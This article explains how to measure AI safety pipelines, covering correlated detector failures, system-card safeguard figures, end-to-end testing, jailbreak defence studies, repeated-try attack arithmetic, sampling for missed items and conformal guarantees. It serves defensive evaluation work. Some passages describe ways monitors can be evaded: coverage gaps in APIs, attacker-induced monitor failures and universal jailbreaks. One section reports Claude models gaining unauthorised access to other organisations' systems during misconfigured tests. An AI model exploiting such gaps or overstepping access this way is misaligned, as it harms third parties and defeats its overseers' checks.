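Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Using different programming languages did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

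Majority voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting could not remove the common mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Larger differences between the stages seem to help more. Chen found that, among models of similar quality, a group with less correlated errors did better than repeated answers from one model. Han recommends changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind. Anthropic, for example, pairs a probe with a text classifier.

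The detector with the worse individual score may be the better second layer. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of unsafe items and the team is choosing a second detector to run in parallel. If the second detector also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first layer's, both miss 3.7% of unsafe items. If it instead misses 20%, but independently of the first layer, both miss only 2%.

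## Testing the pipeline as a whole

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives separate scores for three safeguards against help with biological weapons. The agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs, responded safely to 87.9% of a set of hard prompts. A fast topic classifier that flags content about biology had a recall of 96.0%. A reasoning model that then reads the flagged content and blocks dangerous material had a recall of 83.8%.

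Each score comes from a different test, so multiplying them may not give the failure rate of the whole pipeline. The agent fails on 12.1% of prompts, and the two monitors in sequence would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or 80.4%, of those failures. About 2.4% of hard prompts would then get a dangerous answer.

| Safeguard | Test items | What it had to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Prompts from red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | No distinction to draw; graders judged whether its responses were safe |
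| Topic classifier | A sample resembling everyday traffic | Biology from all other subjects |
| Reasoning monitor | Borderline cases, and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed | Dangerous biology from other biology |

The agent responded safely 96.9% of the time on a second set of prompts, which was filtered to resemble risky production traffic. With that score, the same multiplication gives 0.6% instead of 2.4%.

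The monitors' scores could understate or overstate how well they would work in the pipeline. They could be too low because the classifier may recognise a request about growing a virus more easily than a passing mention of a gene, and the reasoning monitor may do better on ordinary dangerous content than on a test built partly from old failures. The monitors also scan user messages, tool calls and the final output, so they may get several chances to catch one exchange. The scores could be too high because a prompt that fools the agent may also fool the monitors, which is the dependence problem from the previous section.

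OpenAI also tested the whole system, but those tests don't show how often attacks succeed. Sixteen experts attacked a pre-release version and made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's thresholds for biological risk. Calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts behind those submissions. OpenAI also changed the system afterwards by fixing the problems it confirmed.

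### What the 2026 cards add

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) comes closer to giving a rate for real traffic. OpenAI took conversations representative of an earlier model's traffic, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 0.0466% of replies would break its harassment policy. This estimate is for the model alone. OpenAI expects a lower rate in actual use, where other safeguards also act, but the estimate doesn't measure how much lower.

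OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a system-level result from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. The figures for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%.

Judging the change requires both numbers. Suppose 1% of 100,000 biology requests are harmful. Astra, the newer system, would refuse 167 more harmful requests than Sol, and about 3,660 more benign ones. Astra is better only if answering one harmful request is worse than refusing about 22 benign ones. The benign requests in a biosecurity test are probably harder to judge than everyday questions, so the real trade-off may be more favourable to Astra.

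In OpenAI's tests, Astra without the extra safeguards responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts and 97.0% of prompts with both harmful and legitimate uses. Adding safeguards should not make a model less safe, so the gap between these scores and SecureBio's 82.9% must come mostly from differences between the tests. A general answer with no usable detail can count as safe in one test and as a failure to refuse in another. When SecureBio assessed Sol, it noted that the answers that weren't refusals varied a lot in risk.

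The Astra card also evaluates the two tiers of its misuse monitor as a single system. This avoids having to multiply the tiers' recalls, but it leaves out the model's own refusals.

### Running the same items twice

The most informative end-to-end test runs the same items with the pipeline on and off. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of monitors for systems that interpret images and other sensor data, describes how researchers replay a simulated scenario with and without the monitor. They then count the dangerous mistakes it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily.

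A team can test a language-model pipeline in much the same way:

1. Decide whether one item is a message, a conversation or a sustained attempt to get something harmful.
2. Run every item with the safeguards off, in a closed test environment, and again with them on.
3. Have people judge both results without knowing which is which.
4. Count how many items the pipeline fixed, left unsafe, broke and left good.

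The choice of unit can change the measured failure rate by a large factor. If 1,000 conversations have 20 replies each, and 50 of the conversations contain one unsafe reply, the failure rate is 5% per conversation but 0.25% per reply. The unit should match the harm. One reply is enough for an insult, but OpenAI's account of how someone might misuse ChatGPT Agent to build a biological weapon involves weeks or months of persistent questioning.

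In the earlier example with 100,000 items at 1% prevalence, the four counts would be:

| | Unsafe or useless with pipeline on | Good with pipeline on |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe with pipeline off | 145 left unsafe | 855 fixed |
| Good with pipeline off | 99 broken | 98,901 left good |

Logs from the gate then show which of the 145 were misses and which were failed repairs.

Some items will change between the two runs by chance, as happened in Polat and colleagues' chemistry tests. Reusing saved replies prevents this, but it doesn't work for an agent, because a block at one step changes everything the agent does afterwards. The team can instead run each task several times with the safeguards off and measure how often the result changes by chance.

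Judges should look at everything that reached the user, not only the final answer. OpenAI acknowledges that dangerous biological information could appear briefly in a summary of ChatGPT Agent's reasoning even if the system later blocked the answer, though it considers the risk limited. One of Astra's monitors runs while the agent works, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. Judges should count an item as left unsafe if the system stops it too late.

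### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, turn this comparison into three measures. They developed them for machines such as drones and self-driving cars, but the definitions also suit a safety pipeline. Each outcome gets a safety score and a usefulness score, both from 0 to 1. Averaged over all test items:

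- Safety gain = safety with the pipeline − safety without it
- Residual hazard = safety of a perfect system − safety with the pipeline
- Availability cost = usefulness without the pipeline − usefulness with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard without the pipeline. In the example, they are 0.00855 and 0.00145, which add up to the original 1%. If the 99 broken items are useless but harmless, the loss of availability is 0.00099.

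Scores can fall between 0 and 1. An insult that gets past the pipeline might score 0.99 for safety, and usable weapons instructions might score 0. A passable answer from a fallback model might score 0.7 for usefulness. False alarms can also reduce safety, as when a system refuses to tell someone what to do after an overdose. If that happens often enough, the safety gain is negative. Guerin and colleagues point out that coverage and selective risk, the standard measures of selective classification, can't represent harm from false alarms.

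*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. Without monitors, about 20% of images led to errors, a residual hazard of 0.202. With all three kinds of monitor running, the system correctly rejected about half the sources of error, which raised safety by about 0.1 but lowered availability by about 0.3.

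Guerin and colleagues also warn that the results hold only for the model and conditions tested, so an upgraded model needs a new test.

#### Counting the items left unanswered

A pipeline can lower its apparent error rate by refusing more requests. Suppose 1,000 requests include 40 unsafe ones, and the pipeline refuses 30 of those along with 200 safe ones. It answers 770 requests, 10 of them unsafe, so 1.3% of its answers are errors. A stricter version refuses 35 unsafe requests and 500 safe ones, and the error rate among its answers falls to 1.1%.

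Over all 1,000 requests, the first version makes 210 errors and the second makes 505. A team may still prefer the stricter second version if escapes are dangerous enough, but it should weigh the 300 extra refusals when choosing. The error total should also include time-outs, crashes and unreadable replies.

### Traffic that the gate never sees

An unsafe item that bypasses the gate is a miss, even though a test of the gate would never include it. The recall that matters is therefore:

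recall over all traffic = share of unsafe items that reach the gate × recall on those items

Suppose a gate with 95% recall screens 98% of a company's traffic, but a fifth of the unsafe requests arrive through an old interface the gate doesn't cover. Recall over all traffic is then 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. The 98% figure is almost irrelevant to this result. The share of unsafe traffic the gate covers may fall further once attackers discover the gap.

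Some current products have gaps of this kind. Astra's misalignment monitor checks whether an agent is exceeding its instructions, but OpenAI doesn't apply it to one of its APIs. OpenAI's reason is that the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there, so the gap may matter little. On another API, the monitor checks some requests but can't connect them into a complete record of the agent's work or automatically pause the conversation.

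Coverage can also depend on the customer. For GPT-5.4's cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI used classifiers to block high-risk messages where it kept no customer data and the user had not joined its trusted access programme. Where it did keep data, it relied on monitoring and later action against offenders. A combined rate would not describe either group accurately, so an end-to-end test has to measure each route separately.

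Even a gate that covers every route can fail to run. The ChatGPT Agent card lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both monitors. If this means a monitor fails to run on up to one item in 1,000, the effect on ordinary traffic is small. The effect could be much larger if an attacker can cause the failure, for example with an enormous file, and the system lets unchecked items through. Testers should switch the gate off and see what the pipeline does.

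### Defences measured alone and together

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) is a rare comparison of defences tested separately and in combination. Luo and Han collected 15 defences and 19 known attacks, then measured how much each defence reduced the success of five representative attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They also measured the quality of three other models' answers to ordinary requests.

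One combination uses two models that screen prompts and two that screen replies. Any of the four can block an exchange.

| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt screeners alone | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Reply screeners alone | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Both, if the effects multiplied | 97.1% | −13.9% |
| Both, as measured | 94.6% | −7.8% |

The combination left 5.4% of the original attack success, nearly twice the 2.9% predicted by multiplying the stages' individual rates. The loss of quality was much smaller than predicted, probably because the screeners spoil many of the same answers. These figures are averages over several attacks and models, so multiplying them would give only an approximate prediction even if the stages failed independently.

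The order of stages can also matter. When two techniques altered a prompt before it reached the model, attack success fell by 30.5% in one order and 21.9% in the other. Testing each technique separately can't reveal this difference.

Luo and Han then tried their recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The four screeners reduced attack success by 92.3% and 96.1%, respectively. A lighter option with two prompt screeners reduced it by 90.4% and 84.8%.

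Which option does less damage depends on the test. The four screeners refused 7–8% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while the lighter option refused only 1.2%. But on ordinary requests, the four screeners reduced answer quality by about 2%, and the lighter option reduced it by 6–10%. A team that ran only one of these tests could pick the wrong system for its users, so the safe items in an end-to-end test need to include both ordinary requests and ones that look harmful.

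The results may overstate how well the defences work. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against unprotected models, and an attacker who knew the defences might choose different ones. The study also covers only single-message attacks. The researchers acknowledge that their method, which picks the best defences at each stage before combining them, can miss two mediocre defences that work well together.

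### Repeated tries

A per-message rate understates the risk from someone who can keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability a, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of a set of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. If each try independently has a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 19%. But if 0.21% of attacks always succeed and the rest never do, repeating the same attack leaves the chance of success at 0.21%.

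Luo and Han's data show how far real systems can be from either extreme. For their baseline, they tested 100 harmful goals on models without added defences, using requests with no jailbreak technique. They counted a goal as a success for the attacker if any try worked. The last column is calculated from the five-try result, assuming that every try on every goal has the same independent chance of success.

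| Model | 5 tries | 15 tries | 36 tries | 80 tries | 80 tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% | 56% |

Repeating the same request was enough to make Vicuna comply with almost every goal. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 refused most goals every time, and further tries added little, so the formula would have greatly overestimated the risk for these two models. These rows don't give an upper limit on the risk, because an attacker who changes approach between tries should do better.

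Attack success rates are comparable only if the attacks were allowed the same number of tries. Some studies report the average success rate of a single try, and others report the share of goals reached within a budget of tries. Luo and Han gave every attack in a group the same budget, from 5 to 80 queries. OpenAI reports one jailbreak test as a curve, in which the model succeeds at n tries only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A curve is more useful than one number because readers can look up the result for the number of tries they expect an attacker to make.

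#### When one answer is not enough

Some harmful projects require many answers, which helps the defender. Suppose an attacker needs ten different answers, and each try has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. With 50 tries for each answer, the attacker has a 64% chance of getting any particular one, but only about a 1% chance of getting all ten. With 200 tries for each answer, the chance of getting all ten rises to 84%.

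Banning accounts also lowers the attacker's chances. If every blocked try carries a 5% risk of a ban, the attacker has a 29% chance of getting one answer before losing the account, and about a four-in-a-million chance of getting all ten. Bans give little protection if the attacker can open new accounts freely, which is why OpenAI includes measures against repeat offenders in its safeguards.

A universal jailbreak also defeats this protection, because the successes are no longer independent. Someone who finds such a jailbreak can get the other nine answers with little further effort. The right measure for a sustained attempt is then the time and skill needed to find the jailbreak and the chance of detection during the search.

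### Finding the stage at fault

Once an end-to-end test has found errors, the team needs to know which stage to improve. One method is to replace each stage in turn with a perfect one and repeat the test. To simulate a perfect gate, the team sends the corrector exactly the items that people have labelled unsafe. To simulate a perfect corrector, people supply the right result for every item the real gate flags.

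In the example with 100,000 items, the real pipeline leaves 244 errors. A perfect gate would reduce that to 50, and a perfect corrector would reduce it to 100. The gate is therefore the better place to start if both stages are equally easy to improve.

The two improvements, 194 and 144, add up to more than the 244 total errors because fixing either stage prevents the same 99 errors. These are the broken items, which require both a false alarm and a faulty correction, so it makes no sense to assign each one to a single stage.

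The team must judge each replacement by the pipeline's final result. The crop insurance study instead used one stage's own score. Replacing a stage with a perfect one shows only the most that improving that stage could achieve. If the realistic options are a slightly better gate and a much better corrector, the team should test those two.

#### Misses or failed repairs?

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a system that prepares text for fact-checking by splitting compound sentences into separate claims. A gate checks the result against fixed rules, and a repair program changes it only if the gate finds a fault. Across 8,800 cases, the system left 836 outputs (9.5%) unchanged even though they contained claims it should have split. The rate ranged from 1.5% to 15% depending on the language model that did the splitting.

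Tran and colleagues call these cases false negatives of the gate, but they identified them by comparing outputs with and without repair. This comparison can't distinguish outputs that the gate passed from outputs that it flagged but the repair program failed to change. Failed repairs are probably more common, because the measure of faults uses the same sentence-parsing test as the gate, so the gate should have flagged nearly all of the 836. If so, a better gate would help very little.

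The count also leaves out some real misses. People checked 200 outputs, and the parsing test detected only 89.5% of the faults they found. A fault that the test can't recognise gets past the gate and isn't counted in the 9.5%. The 9.5% also isn't the gate's miss rate, because it is a share of all cases rather than of faulty ones.

A second figure in the study has a similar problem. According to the main text, a single repair pass resolves the faults in 99.93% of cases. The appendix shows that this is the share of cases where repair added no faults, including every case where it did nothing. Reporting separate counts of items fixed and items left unchanged would have prevented the confusion.

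### When a better stage makes a worse pipeline

Improving one stage can increase the errors that leave the pipeline, because how well later stages catch errors may depend on how the earlier one fails. Suppose a rewriter repairs 500 of 1,000 unsafe replies, and its failures are so obvious that a final check catches 95% of them, so 25 unsafe replies get out. A new rewriter repairs 800, but its 200 failures read smoothly and the final check catches only half. Now 100 get out, even though the new rewriter does better when tested alone.

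The new version also gives 300 more users a useful answer instead of a refusal, so some teams might still choose it. But testing the rewriter alone would show only the benefit. Retraining the final check on the new rewriter's failures might recover much of the loss.

The same component can also help in one setting and do harm in another. Tran and colleagues measured the accuracy of a fact-checker with and without a preliminary step that splits claims. Their own splitting method raised accuracy on all five collections of claims, by 0.2 to 26 percentage points. An older method raised it from 54% to 75% on scientific claims, but lowered it from 69% to 49% on claims about COVID-19. They attribute such losses to splitting that goes too far and drops details like dates or the source of a statement.

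### What component tests are still good for

End-to-end tests take a lot of computation. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra with its safeguards used 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding computation for the attacking models. Testing one classifier on saved conversations takes far less, so developers can do it after every change.

Component tests can also give early warning of changes in the whole system. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the share of benign biology requests that the model itself refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2% in OpenAI's tests. SecureBio's later test of the whole system showed a larger increase, from 1% to 4.7%. It is also worth continuing to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI does, because if a monitor fails or doesn't cover some interface, the whole system's score is the model's own score.

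Tests of individual stages also locate faults, but end-to-end tests can too if they record what each stage did. The four private organisations that attacked Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. This helped them search for weak points more systematically than an ordinary user could, and the developers could use the same information to find which stage had let an attack through.

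The best argument for component tests is that some failures are too rare to find by testing the whole system on ordinary traffic. Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply 466 times in a million, as in the harassment estimate for GPT-5.4, and a monitor misses 20% of those. Then about 93 replies in a million would be unsafe and reach users. A random test of 10,000 replies would contain about one of these, too few to measure their rate reliably.

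A test in two linked steps can avoid this problem. The team generates a million replies with the model alone, finds the 466 unsafe ones, and runs the monitor on those. The two rates can then be multiplied, because the second measures how well the monitor performs on this model's own failures, something the ChatGPT Agent figures do not measure.

The linked test still depends on finding the unsafe replies. People can't read a million replies, so the team needs an automatic labeller, which may miss the same replies as the monitor. In that case, the worst failures would be missing from the 466, and the monitor's recall would look better than it is. The team could look for these failures by having people read a random sample of the replies the labeller called safe.

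## Estimating unseen misses and bounding the total

A team that reviews only the items its gate flags can't work out the gate's recall. The review shows how many unsafe items the gate caught, but recall also depends on how many it missed, and those are among the passed items, which nobody read.

### Verification bias

Medical tests have the same problem. Doctors order a biopsy for most patients whose scan is positive and for few whose scan is negative. Most patients with confirmed disease are therefore ones the scan detected, which makes the scan look better than it is. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) shows how to correct for this distortion, known as verification bias.

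The example gate receives 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are unsafe. It flags 900 of those, along with 1,980 safe items. Suppose people review every flagged item and a random 1% of the passed ones. The 971 passed items they read will contain about one unsafe item. If the team simply pools all its reviews, it has about 901 unsafe items, of which the gate caught 900, so recall appears to be 99.9% when it is actually 90%. The false alarm rate appears to be 67% instead of 2%, because the gate flagged 1,980 of the 2,950 safe items that people reviewed.

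The correction weights each reviewed item by the number of items it represents. The team read one in every 100 passed items, so the single miss counts as 100 misses and the 970 safe items count as 97,000. This gives a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%.

This works only if the team knows how likely each passed item was to be reviewed. It fails if passed items reach reviewers mainly through complaints. Someone who receives an insult may report it, but someone who asked for weapons instructions and got them won't.

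Chains of detectors create the same gap between stages. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the better classifier runs only on exchanges that the first stage escalates, so the logs contain none of its verdicts on the rest. Running it on a random 1% of the rest would provide a sample of those verdicts. If the first stage escalates 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe did, this would increase the second stage's computation by about 17%.

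### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a gate flags 900 unsafe items and passes a million others. The team reads a random sample of 3,000 passed items and finds nothing unsafe. This result doesn't establish that the gate misses almost nothing.

If a share p of the passed items is unsafe, the chance that 3,000 random items are all safe is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. A clean sample is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 0.1%, or 1,000 misses in a million passed items. With 900 unsafe items caught, recall could be as low as 900 / 1,900, or 47%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n clean items, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

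| Passed items read, none unsafe | Misses could be as many as | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 75% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 97% |

These limits assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they overlook 30% of unsafe items, as volunteers did with rare targets in the visual search experiment, the clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to about 1,430 misses and recall as low as 39%. Wrongly marking safe items as unsafe distorts the estimate too. A reviewer who does this for one safe item in 1,000 will report about three misses in the sample, which scale up to 1,000 misses that may not exist. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss.

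The rule also limits what a test without false alarms can show. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear weapons queries on synthetic conversations. It detected 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all items correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test items were weapons queries, which are very rare in real traffic. If a test contains 100 harmless items and the classifier flags none, the true false alarm rate could still be 3%, or 30,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. Even that limit applies only to harmless conversations that resemble the synthetic ones.

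### Sampling where misses are likely

Random sampling wastes most of the reviewers' effort on obviously safe items. A team can find more misses with the same number of labels if it samples heavily just below the gate's threshold and then weights the results. The table gives an invented example with the same million passed items and the same 3,000 reviews.

| Gate score | Passed items | Items read | Unsafe items found | Each one counts as | Estimated misses |
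|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,500 | 30 | 6.7 | 200 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Low | 900,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 31 | | 290 |

The estimated recall is 900 / 1,190, or 76%. If 290 is the true number of misses, a uniform sample of 3,000 would contain 0.87 of them on average and none about 42% of the time.

The uniform sample gives a better upper limit on misses. By the rule of three, 500 clean items in the low band are consistent with up to 5,400 misses there, so recall could be as low as 14%. One unsafe item among those 500 would have lowered the recall estimate from 76% to 30%. Reading 2,200 low-scoring items instead of 500 would lower the limit for that band to about 1,200, but make the estimate near the threshold less precise.

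The low band deserves that attention, since confident misses can be the most common kind, as they were when GuardChain met unfamiliar attacks.

### Comparing with a stronger detector

A slower, better detector can search far more passed items than people can. The team runs it on a sample of all traffic and counts how many of the items it flags were also flagged by the gate.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, judged a new Anthropic monitor this way. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude notes whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The assessment needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

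On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations self-assessment would flag about 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so the priority score matters a lot to reviewers.

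#### What the reference cannot reveal

The 78% measures agreement with another detector, which may also miss some harmful conversations. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. It might flag none of the other 200 or all of them, so its true recall could be from 62% to 82%.

The false-alarm count is uncertain in the same way. If self-assessment correctly flags a conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts the flag as a false alarm. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

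Agreement between Claude and the reference classifier is less informative if they share training. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Claude learned from assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Later training rewarded Claude for giving priorities close to that model's. If the reference classifier runs on Mythos Preview or a close relative, Claude may have learned its blind spots, and the two would then agree on conversations that both get wrong.

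In one experiment described in the report, leaving cyberattacks or fraud out of the training examples hardly lowered detection of either, and recall on fraud ranged from 80% to more than 90%. This is reassuring because it shows that Claude does more than memorise the categories in its training examples. But the experiment could test only categories that somebody already knew to label.

Two detectors can also give a rough estimate of how many harmful conversations both missed. Suppose both flag the same 600 harmful conversations, detector A alone flags another 200, and detector B alone flags another 100. If their misses are independent, both missed about 200 × 100 / 600, or 33. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Detectors tend to miss the same items, so the true number is probably higher. The method also can't count anything in a shared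 blind spot, so a random sample of conversations that neither detector flagged is still necessary.

#### A search that missed a whole set

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes misses found almost by accident. A misconfiguration had connected some cybersecurity tests to the open internet, and Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had overlooked.

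Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four out of four is weak evidence of high recall, because a search that finds only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Random sampling could hardly improve on that evidence. If people read 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the scan passed and found nothing, the rule of three would still allow up to 472,000 incidents. A better argument for the search is that an incident requires internet access, which usually leaves an address in the transcript. Checking whether the scan flags transcripts from systems known to have been online would test that argument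 directly.

### Splitting an error budget

Once a team has an upper limit for each kind of failure, it can add the limits to bound the total failure rate. If each of three stages fails on at most 1% of items, then at most 3% of items fail at one or more stages. This limit holds however the stages depend on each other, because overlap in their failures lowers the total. Statisticians call it the union bound, and dividing a total allowance equally among the stages is a Bonferroni correction.

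All the percentages need the same denominator. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stage that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets 2 of them wrong. Its error rate on accepted queries is 20%, but it adds 2 percentage points to the error rate of the whole system.

Suppose the team sets such a budget for the example pipeline, allowing errors on 0.3% of all items: 0.15% for misses, 0.05% for failed repairs and 0.10% for broken safe items. With 100 misses, 45 failed repairs and 99 broken safe items among 100,000 items, the pipeline meets all three limits. If traffic changes and failed repairs rise to 0.08%, the total is still within budget, but failed repairs exceed their own limit, so the team knows that the corrector is getting worse.

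If the team estimates three upper limits, each with 95% confidence, it can be only 85% confident that all three are right, because the three 5% chances of error can add up to 15%. To be 95% confident in the total, it needs about 98.3% confidence in each limit. After n clean items, each limit is then about 4.1/n, rather than the 3/n given by the rule of three.

### Guarantees from held-out items

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold that guarantees an average error rate. The guarantee does not depend on how the detector works or how good it is.

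Suppose a team has 999 unsafe items and wants the gate to catch at least 95% of future ones. The team scores all 999 with the gate and sets the threshold at the 50th lowest score. A new unsafe item from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50 and getting past the gate.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new item with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities. If the 999 items all came from the gate's past flags, the guarantee covers only the kinds of unsafe item that the gate already catches, which reintroduces verification bias. A poor detector can also meet the target with a threshold so low that it flags nearly everything.

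For a classifier with several possible labels, the method produces a set of labels for each item instead of a single answer, and guarantees that the set contains the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. A system can act when the set contains one label and escalate when it contains more.

#### From one stage to a chain

These guarantees don't automatically carry over to a chain. If three stages each cover the true label for 90% of items, all three might cover it for only 70%. Three papers from 2026 address this in different ways, depending on how much control the designer has over the stages.

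*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) covers pipelines whose stages already exist and can't be recalibrated together, perhaps because they come from different suppliers. Li bounds the total error by adding up the stages' error budgets, so the guarantee holds however their errors overlap. The test system classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of any attack. With a target of 90%, both stages' prediction sets contained the true label for 92.7% of items on average, across six language models and two data sets.

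Adding up the budgets can overstate the risk when the stages fail on the same items, so Li tried to measure the overlap and subtract it. When an audit included both stages' results and was large enough, this made the limit 13.7% tighter. With a smaller audit, the limit was looser than with simple addition, because the uncertainty in the overlap outweighed the gain from subtracting it. An audit that combined separate certificates for each stage with a limit on their overlap tightened the limit on the total by only 0.6% on average. Few safety teams will find the extra labelling worthwhile.

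A team that can run every stage on the same labelled items can calibrate the stages jointly. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) does this for a system that finds names in text, links them to entries in a knowledge base and assigns each a type. Each stage gives every item a score that increases with uncertainty. Kotte keeps only the highest of the three scores and sets one threshold on it. If the highest score is below the threshold, all three are, so the ordinary guarantee for a single score covers the whole chain.

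With a target of 90%, joint calibration kept all three stages within the threshold for 96.4% of items. Splitting the budget equally gave 93.4%, and calibrating each stage separately gave 86.5%, below the target. But with a target of 80%, joint calibration reached only 76.6%, while the split budget reached 88.7%.

Sun and colleagues study a cascade of three language models in which each model either answers a question or passes it on. They divide a total error budget among the models and test each model against its share, using data not used to choose the thresholds. The cascade runs only if every stage passes. Otherwise, the system uses a fallback chosen in advance. This keeps the average risk that a stage accepts a wrong answer within the budget, but the average includes cases where the cascade fails the test and never runs.

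The reported error budget of 45% is far too loose for a safety system. The observed error rates were lower, at 17%, 24% and 35% on three sets of questions. The middle model alone was more accurate than the certified cascade on all three sets and cost less to run. In one case with a 25% budget, the estimated errors totaled 18%, but the whole cascade failed because the last stage slightly exceeded its own share. Stage budgets help locate a problem, but dividing the budget poorly can cause a system that meets its overall target to fail.

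Tight error budgets require many test items. A stage that makes m mistakes on n test items passes only if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than its budget. With 318 test items, as in two of the stages, a stage can't meet a budget below 0.31% even if it makes no mistakes. A budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 items, with no mistakes. That is about a third of what the rule of three requires, because this guarantee is weaker. It limits the average risk over many repetitions of the procedure but doesn't give 95% confidence in the system that passed. A stage with a true error rate of 0.2%, twice the budget, would still pass a 999-item test about one time in seven.

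#### Which errors the guarantees count

Each of the three guarantees covers a particular kind of error, which may not be the harm that a safety team has in mind.

| Guarantee | What counts as an error | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Li | The true label is missing from any stage's set | Sets too broad to act on, and mistakes made after escalation |
| Kotte | Any stage's score is above the shared threshold | Confident wrong answers, with the scores used in the tests |
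| Sun and colleagues | A stage accepts a wrong answer | Wrong answers from the fallback |

The gap is largest in Kotte's tests. The theorem allows scores based on the true answer, but the tests used each model's confidence in its own top answer. The 96.4% is therefore the share of items on which all three models were confident enough, and some of those answers may have been wrong. A safety team that uses joint calibration should base its scores on labels that people have checked.

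Sun and colleagues count every fallback answer as zero error. That is reasonable if the fallback is a refusal and the team cares only about escapes. If the fallback is an unguarded model, a cascade that fails its test has a certified risk of zero however many dangerous answers the fallback gives. In their tests, only 3 of 300 questions on one set and none on the others reached the end of the running cascade without an accepted answer, so counting fallback answers as zero error had little effect on those results.

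All three guarantees also hold only on average across items. When Kotte sorted the test items into fifths by difficulty, joint calibration covered every item in the four easiest fifths and 82% of those in the hardest. The overall figure of 96% is accurate for ordinary users, but an attacker will pick items from the hardest fifth.

### When users adapt or traffic shifts

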